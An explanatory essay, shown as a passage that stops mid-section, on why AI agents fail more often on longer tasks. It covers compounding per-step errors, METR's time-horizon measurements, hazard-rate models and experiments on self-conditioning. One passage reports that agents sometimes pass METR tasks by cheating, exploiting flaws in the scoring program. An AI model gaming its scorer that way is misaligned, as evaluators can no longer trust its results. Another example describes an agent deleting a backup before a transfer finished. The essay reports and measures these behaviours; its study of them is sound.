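# Why AI agents fail more often as tasks get longer

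## What makes a task long, and how small errors multiply

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action until it stops. People use agents to write software, search the web and run databases. An agent that does a ten-minute job well will often fail at a ten-hour job of the same kind, partly because a longer job has more chances to go wrong. Simple arithmetic can estimate this effect, but its assumptions don't always hold for real agents, so some long tasks go worse than it predicts and others go far better.

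### The agent loop

Suppose a small web shop charges some customers the wrong tax, and its owner asks an agent to fix the bug. The shop's code is in a repository, a folder that also stores the history of every change. The agent's model starts with the owner's instruction and a list of tools, and it asks to search the code for the word "tax". Other software runs the search and adds the result, a list of eleven places, to the text the model will read next. The model then asks to open one of the files, edits a line, runs the shop's tests, finds that two fail, and edits again. Each turn of this loop is a step, which consists of the model's reasoning, its action and the result. The whole repair might take fifteen steps.

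The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop and supplies the tools. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, uses the word for the logic that connects the user, the model and the tools. The loop's design goes back to ReAct, a 2023 method that alternates a thought, an action and an observation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, still counts it as the dominant design.

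Before each step, the model reads its context, which consists of the instruction, the earlier steps, and the contents of the files it has opened. The context grows with every step and has a maximum size. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that when a Codex session reaches that limit, the harness replaces the full history with a smaller version, a process called compaction. This keeps a long job going, but it may drop a detail that the agent will need twenty steps later.

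A verifier, which can be a test, a person or another model, must also judge whether the repair is right. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, distinguishes the transcript of a run (everything the agent wrote and did) from its outcome (the state of the world at the end). A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In the web shop, all the tests may pass while the tax is still wrong for one country that no test covers.

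### Four measures of length

"Long" can mean at least four things for such a job, and writers on agents often slide from one to another.

The most familiar measure of a task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. The research organisation METR bases its time horizons on this measure. It applies to almost any job that people do, which makes it good for comparisons, but it doesn't show what about a four-hour task causes an agent to fail.

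The number of dependent steps counts actions that build on the results of earlier ones. A simple job is not a long task just because an agent keeps failing at the same point and needs fifty actions to finish. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a task's "intrinsic horizon" as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. The paper gives a horizon of eight for finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 on a website, however many clicks a particular agent wastes. Even this count is hard to compare across fields. The paper describes robot-control agents that reliably move a single block but fail completely once the task needs three moves in a row, while web agents can still succeed at similar counts.

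Task length can also be measured in tokens of context, the words and word fragments the model has to read. A command that prints a large log file can add a hundred thousand tokens in one step, so a task may be long by this measure but short by the previous one.

Finally, a task's length depends on how many parts must fit together. Ten parts form 45 pairs, any of which might clash, and a hundred parts form 4,950. Wang and colleagues lengthen their test tasks either by adding necessary steps to one task or by joining several independent tasks into one. A joined task needs more actions than the separate tasks combined, because the agent has to switch between goals and check that work on one has not spoiled another. For example, an agent that stacks cubes and then aligns spheres must check that the cubes are still standing.

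A task can be long by one of these measures and short by another. Adding ten thousand numbers one at a time takes ten thousand steps but involves hardly any parts. Changing one line in a tax function that forty other functions call takes perhaps three steps but could do damage in forty places. In ordinary work all four measures tend to rise together, so we can't identify the cause of failure just from a falling success rate on longer tasks.

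### How errors multiply

The simplest model of failure uses only the number of dependent steps. Let p be the per-step accuracy, the chance that one step is right given that the earlier ones were. The chance that the first two steps are both right is p × p, for three it is p × p × p, and for n steps

success over n steps = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

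The formula also runs backwards. To find the longest task that an agent finishes with a chosen probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right (p = 0.99) has even odds (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. If p rises to 0.999, it has even odds at about 693 steps.

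| Per-step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at even odds | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | about 0% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing without a mistake is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that progress can seem to have stalled on single-step tests while models are still improving substantially on long tasks. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains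 less than one point on a single-step test, but it can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Requiring higher reliability makes the tasks an agent can handle much shorter. For any per-step accuracy p, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with 99% per-step accuracy can achieve 99% success only on one-step tasks. To have an even chance of completing a task with a million dependent steps, an agent can make only about seven errors per ten million steps.

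### LeCun's argument and its three assumptions

The formula became well known as an argument against language models altogether. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and then also at Meta, presented it in March 2023 at a New York University public debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* His slides for a talk at MIT that July, LeCun (2023), *Objective-Driven AI*, contain the same argument under the line "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An auto-regressive model produces text one token at a time, each based on those before it. LeCun assumed that every token has some probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he judged the flaw not fixable "without a major redesign". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed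 at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the verdict in September 2025.

The algebra is correct, but LeCun's n counts tokens, while the calculation for agents counts steps. For tokens, the prediction fits poorly with what models do. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that with an error rate of 1% per token, a text would have a 50% chance of still being correct after about 70 tokens. With a rate of 0.1%, it would reach that point after about 700. Models routinely write several coherent pages, so either their error rate per token is tiny or the formula does not describe them.

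*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) takes the second view. It argues that only a small share of tokens, around 9% in one measurement, depends on distant context and carries a real risk of derailing the text, while the rest follow almost automatically. If 90 tokens in a thousand are risky, each with a 1% chance of error, the whole text comes out right about 40% of the time. The plain formula, which applies that 1% to every token, gives less than 0.01%. The success rate therefore falls more slowly, but still exponentially if the risky tokens remain a fixed share of the text. For the decline to be slower than exponential, their number has to grow more slowly than the text does. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they concede that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark. An agent's steps also differ in risk.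 In the web shop, opening a file carries almost none, while deciding which line causes the bug carries much more, and it is unclear how many such decisions a job ten times as long would contain.

The formula depends on three assumptions: errors are independent, every error is fatal, and accuracy stays constant. Miranda sets them out for tokens, and Sinha and colleagues explicitly adopt them for the sake of the calculation.

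Errors that cluster in some jobs are not independent, and clustering can raise the share of jobs an agent finishes. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on the easier half of its jobs and 98.1% on the harder half. Its average is 99%, so the formula predicts that it will finish 37% of its 100-step jobs. But it would finish about 90% of the easier jobs and 15% of the harder ones, or 53% overall. More of its errors fall in jobs that would have failed anyway, leaving more jobs with none.

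The assumption that every error is fatal is much less reasonable for an agent, whose success depends on the final state of the repository, than for a string of tokens, where a wrong word stays on the page. An agent that edits the wrong line, sees a test fail and restores the line has lost only two steps. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning from the second to the first. Suppose that an agent slips on 1% of its steps and, once off track, has a 10% chance of recovering at each step. The chance that it is on track then levels off at about 91%, however long the task goes on. Recovery depends heavily on the verifier, since an agent cannot repair an error that nothing has flagged. Some errors also cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that moves a database and deletes the backup before the transfer is complete.

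The assumption of constant accuracy may not hold, because the text in front of the model changes as the job proceeds. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the case where earlier errors stay in the context and each one raises the risk of the next. The chance of failing at step t is then roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the error rate on a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the risk per step reaches about 7% by step 100. These values are illustrative, and the paper does not fit the formula to data. The extra risk applies only to runs that already contain an error. If every error were fatal, those runs would already have failed, so the effect matters only where recovery is possible. In the two-state example, if the chance of getting back on track dropped from 10% to 1% per step, the share of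 time the agent spends on track would fall towards one half. Accuracy can also change without any error, falling as the context fills up or rising as the agent learns its way around the repository.

The eight cases in the following sections test how far each assumption holds, on tasks ranging from simple sums to building a compiler. Five candidate causes of failure recur in them. The first is multiplying errors, the baseline just described, in which more steps at a constant accuracy mean more chances of a fatal mistake. The second is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. The third is noisy context, in which the model has to find the few lines that matter among old results, dead ends and irrelevant pages. The fourth is integration risk, the chance that parts which work alone fail together, or that a new part breaks an old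 one. The fifth is a verification gap, in which an agent can produce more than it or its tests can reliably check, so mistakes stay in the work and later steps build on them.

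## METR's time-horizon tests: success against human working time

The best-known evidence that agents fail more often on longer tasks comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then runs agents on the same tasks. Several researchers have tried to infer why agents fail from how their success rate declines with task length. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, their success rate would fall exponentially as tasks got longer, and in 2025 that curve seemed to fit the data. A later analysis found a slower decline. Agents might become less likely to fail as they work, but the same decline would appear if some tasks were much harder for them than others of equal length, and repeated runs of the same tasks show large differences of this kind.

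### How METR measures a horizon

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results. The suite has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. If three experts need one, two and eight hours, the ordinary average is 3.7 hours and the geometric mean is 2.5. Where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

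The experts have no prior context for each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time. Each task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

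METR then gives each agent six independent runs at every task, with a limit on time and tokens. An agent can pass by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores it. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. These decisions can change the result, and METR gives three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the cheating.

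To turn the runs into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. As a formula,

success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. For 80% success, (t/h)ᵇ must equal a quarter. METR's original results, from March 2025, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was thus about a quarter of the 50% one, which corresponds to a b of about 1. With that slope, an agent succeeds on 33% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and on 9% of tasks ten times as long.

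A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a person would write and revise in stages. An hour of human work therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of agent steps, which complicates any attempt to explain the curve by errors per step.

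### Current horizons and their uncertainty

Horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* says the model reached the upper limit of what METR's suite could measure. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is much shorter. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours, based on METR's chart, while other reports give just over 3.

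The longest horizons are the least certain. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. As Lee explains, METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't to estimate the model's horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. That leaves plenty of data to support the lower end of the interval but very little to limit the upper end. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

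Small choices in the analysis also matter more as fewer tasks remain hard for the models. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. The choice of tasks can matter even more. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed.

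METR's analysis treats each human time as exact, which introduces another error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the experts' failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many experts fail is probably longer than the successful attempts suggest. The estimated rate of progress is much more robust, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

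METR updated its tests in November 2026, in the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. The analyses of the curve's shape described below predate the update and use the older tasks.

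### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest explanation of the curve in May 2025, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail, this risk is the hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success declines the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

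success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the multiplying-errors formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, because the agent faces the same risk of failure twice. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 71% of half-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. As with steps, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25, which Ord judged close enough given how noisy the data were.

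The model assumes only that a one-hour task carries the same total risk as six ten-minute pieces, or as one twenty-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces, so tasks don't have to divide into equal steps. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them causes the whole task to fail, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He presented this as a suggestion and called for a formal comparison with other curves.

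Ord's essay already included human results that didn't fit a constant hazard rate. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to 25% at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve. (Ord gives 6.25% for twelve hours because he halves the success rate with each doubling of length, although his model squares it.) People might do better than the model predicts because they catch and correct their mistakes. Ord also noted that the human data combine people of different ability, which could explain the result. Even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the combined success rate would fall more slowly than the model predicts.

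### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change as tasks get longer. It adds one number, the shape parameter k, to Ord's formula:

success on a task of length t = 0.5^((t/h)ᵏ)

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for an ageing machine. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so each further hour of a long task adds less risk than the one before.

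Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model. This led Ord to withdraw his hypothesis on 4 February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one. The values of k clustered around 0.6 for agents, compared with about 0.37 for people.

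An agent with k = 0.6 would succeed on about 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, since 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52 and 0.5^1.52 ≈ 0.35. A constant hazard rate would give 25%. On tasks shorter than the horizon, the agent would do worse than a constant hazard rate predicts. It would reach 80% success when (t/h)^0.6 ≈ 0.32, where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, so t ≈ 0.15h. With a 12-hour horizon, it would therefore reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours 50 minutes under a constant hazard rate.

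| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull, typical agent (k = 0.6) | Weibull, people (k = 0.37) | Logistic (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| At half the 50% horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% | 67% |
| At twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| At ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 9% |
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% one | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
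| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% one | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 | 1/99 |

The table shows why a low k is neither good nor bad in itself. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. As models improved, k hardly changed, but the whole curve moved towards longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. A lower k would produce that pattern, but the model's estimated k was like that of other agents. He suspected that the data for any individual model were too noisy to settle the matter.

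METR's logistic curve fits the data only slightly better than Hamilton's Weibull curve, and the two are nearly the same around the 50% horizon. At 99% success, however, the Weibull horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain. Some of the Weibull's extreme values are hard to believe. With k at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, skilled people would reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. Neither curve should be used for a decision that requires an agent to be right 99 times out of 100, unless someone has tested the agent on many tasks at that level.

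### Why the falling rate need not mean steadier agents

METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths and uses only the final result of each run, so it doesn't show when in a run the fatal mistake happened. We therefore can't conclude from k that an agent that gets through the first hour without a fatal mistake has probably understood the problem and will make fewer mistakes afterwards.

The hazard rate can fall across a set of tasks even when it is constant within each one. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, which has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and the other half are hard, with a 30% chance. On one-hour tasks it succeeds 60% of the time on average, so the failure rate for the first hour is 40%. On two-hour tasks it succeeds on 81% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, an average of 45%. This is a quarter lower than 60%, so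 the failure rate for the second hour appears to be 25%. For the third hour it appears to be 16%. The apparent rate falls, even though the agent is no more reliable in later hours, because most runs on hard tasks have already failed and the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones.

The pooled failure rate can fall even as the agent gets worse. If the agent's chance of surviving the second hour dropped to 85% on the easy tasks and 20% on the hard ones, the pooled rate would still fall from 40% to 31%. METR's curve therefore can't rule out self-conditioning, or any other effect that makes later steps more likely to fail. To detect such effects, researchers have to examine the steps within runs or control the difficulty of each step.

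Ord makes the same argument about combining people of different ability, and it weakens the comparison between people and agents. The human data mix many people as well as many tasks, while each agent's data come from one model. The variety among people could by itself lower the human k, so the value of 0.37 is weak evidence that people are better at correcting their mistakes.

### What repeated runs show

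Repeated runs of the same task can show how much of the failure comes from differences between tasks. METR tested a GPT-5 agent, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every two-hour task were a coin toss for an agent with a two-hour horizon, six runs would all succeed on about 1.6% of tasks, all fail on another 1.6%, and have mixed results on the remaining 97%.

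So on about two-thirds of these tasks, the outcome depended almost entirely on the task, not on chance. This also limits how much retrying can help. If each of six attempts were a coin toss, the agent would succeed at least once on 98% of the tasks. In METR's data, it did so on no more than about two-thirds. The figures describe one model and a fairly narrow range of task lengths, and METR doesn't give a similar breakdown for tasks of ten hours or more.

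Consistent failure is compatible with errors multiplying. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 5% of steps would complete a 100-step task less than 1% of the time, so it would almost certainly fail six times in a row. An agent that makes one on 0.01% of steps would complete a task of the same length 99% of the time. The runs do rule out a single error rate for every task, so an agent's error rate must vary a great deal between tasks that take people equally long.

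In OpenAI's measurements of its own research work, agents' success rates also fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of tasks needing two to four hours of human work and 35% of those needing four to eight. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, cutting 46% to 21%. The March estimates were 23% and 13%, while squaring 23% gives 5%. The kind of work mattered more than this difference in length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

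Human time is an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for an agent. An expert may spend eight hours on 500 routine edits or on finding one idea, and an agent may be much better at one than at the other. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve instead, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the systems than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it was close to METR's straight line.

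The flat stretch is hard to explain with a constant risk per minute. If an agent succeeded on 97% of two-minute tasks, the constant-hazard model would predict 63% success on half-hour tasks, because they contain fifteen times as much human work. Fithian's curve implies very little change between those two lengths. The flat stretch also means that equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal progress. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

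### What long tasks demand besides more steps

If the number of steps explains only part of the decline, long tasks must differ from short ones in other ways. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a LessWrong post by a contributor to METR's original study, describes several. The simplest is that longer tasks require more judgement, and models may have worse judgement than people who can write equally good code. A one-minute programming task may mean writing a ten-line function, which either works or doesn't. An eight-hour task involves design decisions that are harder to score, and a month-long one may involve consulting the software's users and keeping the code easy to change.

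METR's November tests offer some support for this. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training may be part of the reason. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It's harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may be unclear for months. The tests show a weakness in judgement, but not how much of the decline on METR's older tasks comes from it, since a program scores all of those.

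Long tasks may also require specialised knowledge. Many of METR's longer tasks involve cryptography or machine learning, and an agent that doesn't know the relevant technique will probably fail however carefully it works. The post's writer doubts this explains much of METR's results, because models know a lot about these fields, but thinks it may matter more for large tasks in general.

An agent on a long task also has to manage its time. It can write a short script without a plan, but to get the best result from eight hours of machine-learning experiments, it has to decide how much time and computing power to give each idea. According to *5 Hypotheses*, models are poor at judging how long their work takes, and they often persist with an approach that is failing. An agent can fail a whole run this way even if it carries out each step correctly.

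According to the post, chance errors on each step are also part of the explanation, but a constant error rate doesn't fit the data, and errors per step alone can't explain why the same model has very different horizons in different fields. Self-conditioning is another possible cause, as is a mismatch with training. A model that has mostly practised short tasks may handle a history of tens of millions of tokens badly because it has rarely encountered one that long.

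These explanations predict different results when an agent repeats a task. If the agent lacks the knowledge or judgement the task requires, it should fail nearly every time. If it fails because of a chance slip, or an early slip that led to others, it should succeed on some runs. GPT-5's results show both patterns, so no single explanation covers them all. Poor time management could produce either pattern, depending on whether the agent always chooses the same bad approach.

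METR's 80% horizon doesn't distinguish an agent that always solves four tasks out of five and never solves the fifth from one that solves each task four times out of five, although anyone who needs the same job done every day would much prefer the first. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that agents' reliability has improved less than their capability. In METR's original data, however, the 80% horizon grew about as fast as the 50% horizon, doubling every 213 days compared with every 212. The two findings are compatible because an agent can solve a larger share of tasks without becoming more consistent on each one.

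METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. He also criticises METR for using a small, unrepresentative group of people to set the human times. METR acknowledges that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially in a later study that judged the work as a whole rather than relying only on automatic tests.

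Agents' time horizons may be much shorter in ordinary work than in METR's tests. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from a general index of AI capability, he estimates that current models' METR-style 80% horizons would be 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Some of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. A specialist may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers who set METR's times, so a task that METR lists as three hours might take a company's own expert less than twenty minutes. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a gap of three or four times, which could come from unclear goals, unfamiliar code and results that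 no program can check.

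## Simple tasks made longer with the plan supplied

METR's long tasks demand more judgement and knowledge than its short ones, so they can't show the effect of length alone. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested length separately by giving models a task they already performed almost perfectly, telling them exactly what to do at each step, and increasing the number of steps. The models still failed, and their accuracy per step fell as the task went on, which breaks the constant-accuracy assumption behind the pⁿ formula. Part of the fall came from the growing context, and part came from the models' own earlier mistakes, which made new ones more likely.

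### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues divide a task into knowledge, planning and execution. An agent booking a flight might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. Execution means carrying out that plan, one lookup after another, and combining each result with the earlier ones. Their experiment supplies the knowledge and the plan, so only execution can go wrong.

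The model reads a list of words, each with a number, and keeps a running total as words arrive. In the sample that the prompt contains, apple is worth 5, banana 0, cherry 7, grape −4, kiwi 2 and mango −1, and two words arrive per turn:

| Turn | Words | Amount to add | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple, banana | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 |
| 2 | cherry, grape | 7 − 4 = 3 | 8 |
| 3 | kiwi, mango | 2 − 1 = 1 | 9 |

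The real test uses a list of a hundred five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In the main experiment, the model receives one word per turn. The list stays in the context throughout, so the model needs no outside knowledge, and each incoming word determines its next step.

The experiment measures accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs that have reached a given turn without any mistake. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. Suppose a model answers 7 instead of 8 at turn 2, then 8 at turn 3. The correct total is 9, but the model correctly added 1, so turn 3 counts as correct. Turn accuracy therefore can't fall just because a model carries an old error forward.

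### How accuracy changed with the number of turns

The main experiment used seven models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Each model had to give its total immediately, without writing out its reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would fail that often only if it were right on less than about 95.5% of turns. At a constant 99%, it would get through 15 turns without a mistake in 86% of runs.

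However, turn accuracy declined as the turns went by, even though later additions were no harder than earlier ones. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive job with practice.

In tests by Sinha and colleagues, models stayed almost perfect over long runs when asked only for lookups or only for sums of two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when the models received numbers directly and had to add them to a running total, and faster when they also had to look up each number. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same sizes of Qwen3 on a counter that goes up by one each turn, and the models kept the count correctly where they had failed at the running sum. The paper attributes the difference to the amount of work per turn, since the sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carried its intermediate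 results through 196 dependent tool calls to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a piece of data. Models can therefore manage a long chain of dependent steps if each step is simple enough and they have a reliable record of their current state.

Around 10% of samples broke the required format, and the paper counts these as mistakes, so some of the errors weren't arithmetic errors. Qwen3-8B broke the format more often because it put its working in the space reserved for the answer, writing "39 + 51 = 90" where only 90 was allowed. The paper considers the overall rate low, but 10% isn't negligible in a task where even a 99% success rate per step would be poor.

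Larger models completed more turns correctly, even though the smaller ones had all the information the task required. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may contain several circuits that do the same job, so their errors partly cancel out. They tried to imitate this by sampling many answers from a smaller model at each turn and taking the most common one, but this improved results only slightly.

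### Planting errors in the history

By turn 100, the model has a long context that includes many of its own mistakes. The length alone may lower turn accuracy, and so may the mistakes. These two explanations are hard to separate in an ordinary run because the context length and the number of mistakes both grow as the run continues.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effects of earlier errors and longer context by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these would be wrong and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The histories were about equally long regardless of how many answers were wrong, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the errors. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since turn 1 must come from the longer context.

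The models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct. Their accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the context grew, but size did not help with the effect of errors in the history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as it filled with errors. A company that tested them only on correct histories would miss this decline and conclude that they could handle a hundred turns.

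The scoring method would seem to penalize a model for correcting an earlier wrong total, since the correction would change that total by an amount scored as wrong. Such corrections are unlikely to explain the result, because without written reasoning even the largest of these models couldn't reliably add up more than six words' values in one turn. They could hardly have recalculated a total of a hundred words.

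The likely cause is how language models are trained. For most of its training, a model learns to predict how a text continues, which is also how it can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In a long run, its own past answers become examples too, so if many of them are wrong, another wrong answer is a plausible continuation. Larger models are better at following the patterns in their context, which would explain why being larger didn't protect them. This remains a hypothesis, because the planted errors show that the history affects accuracy but not what happens inside the model.

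*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found a similar result with a different kind of test. It separately varied the correctness and the length of what a model had already written in a long answer, and each affected the accuracy of what came next. Errors across the earlier text as a whole had roughly twice the effect of errors in the last ten items, so an agent probably can't fix the problem by correcting only its latest error.

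### Why total error can grow with the square of the length

Long before researchers built agents from language models, they knew that one mistake can lead to more. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a good driver steering a car. The driver rarely strays from the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return from the edge. If the program makes a steering mistake, it ends up in a situation it hasn't practised, where it is more likely to make another.

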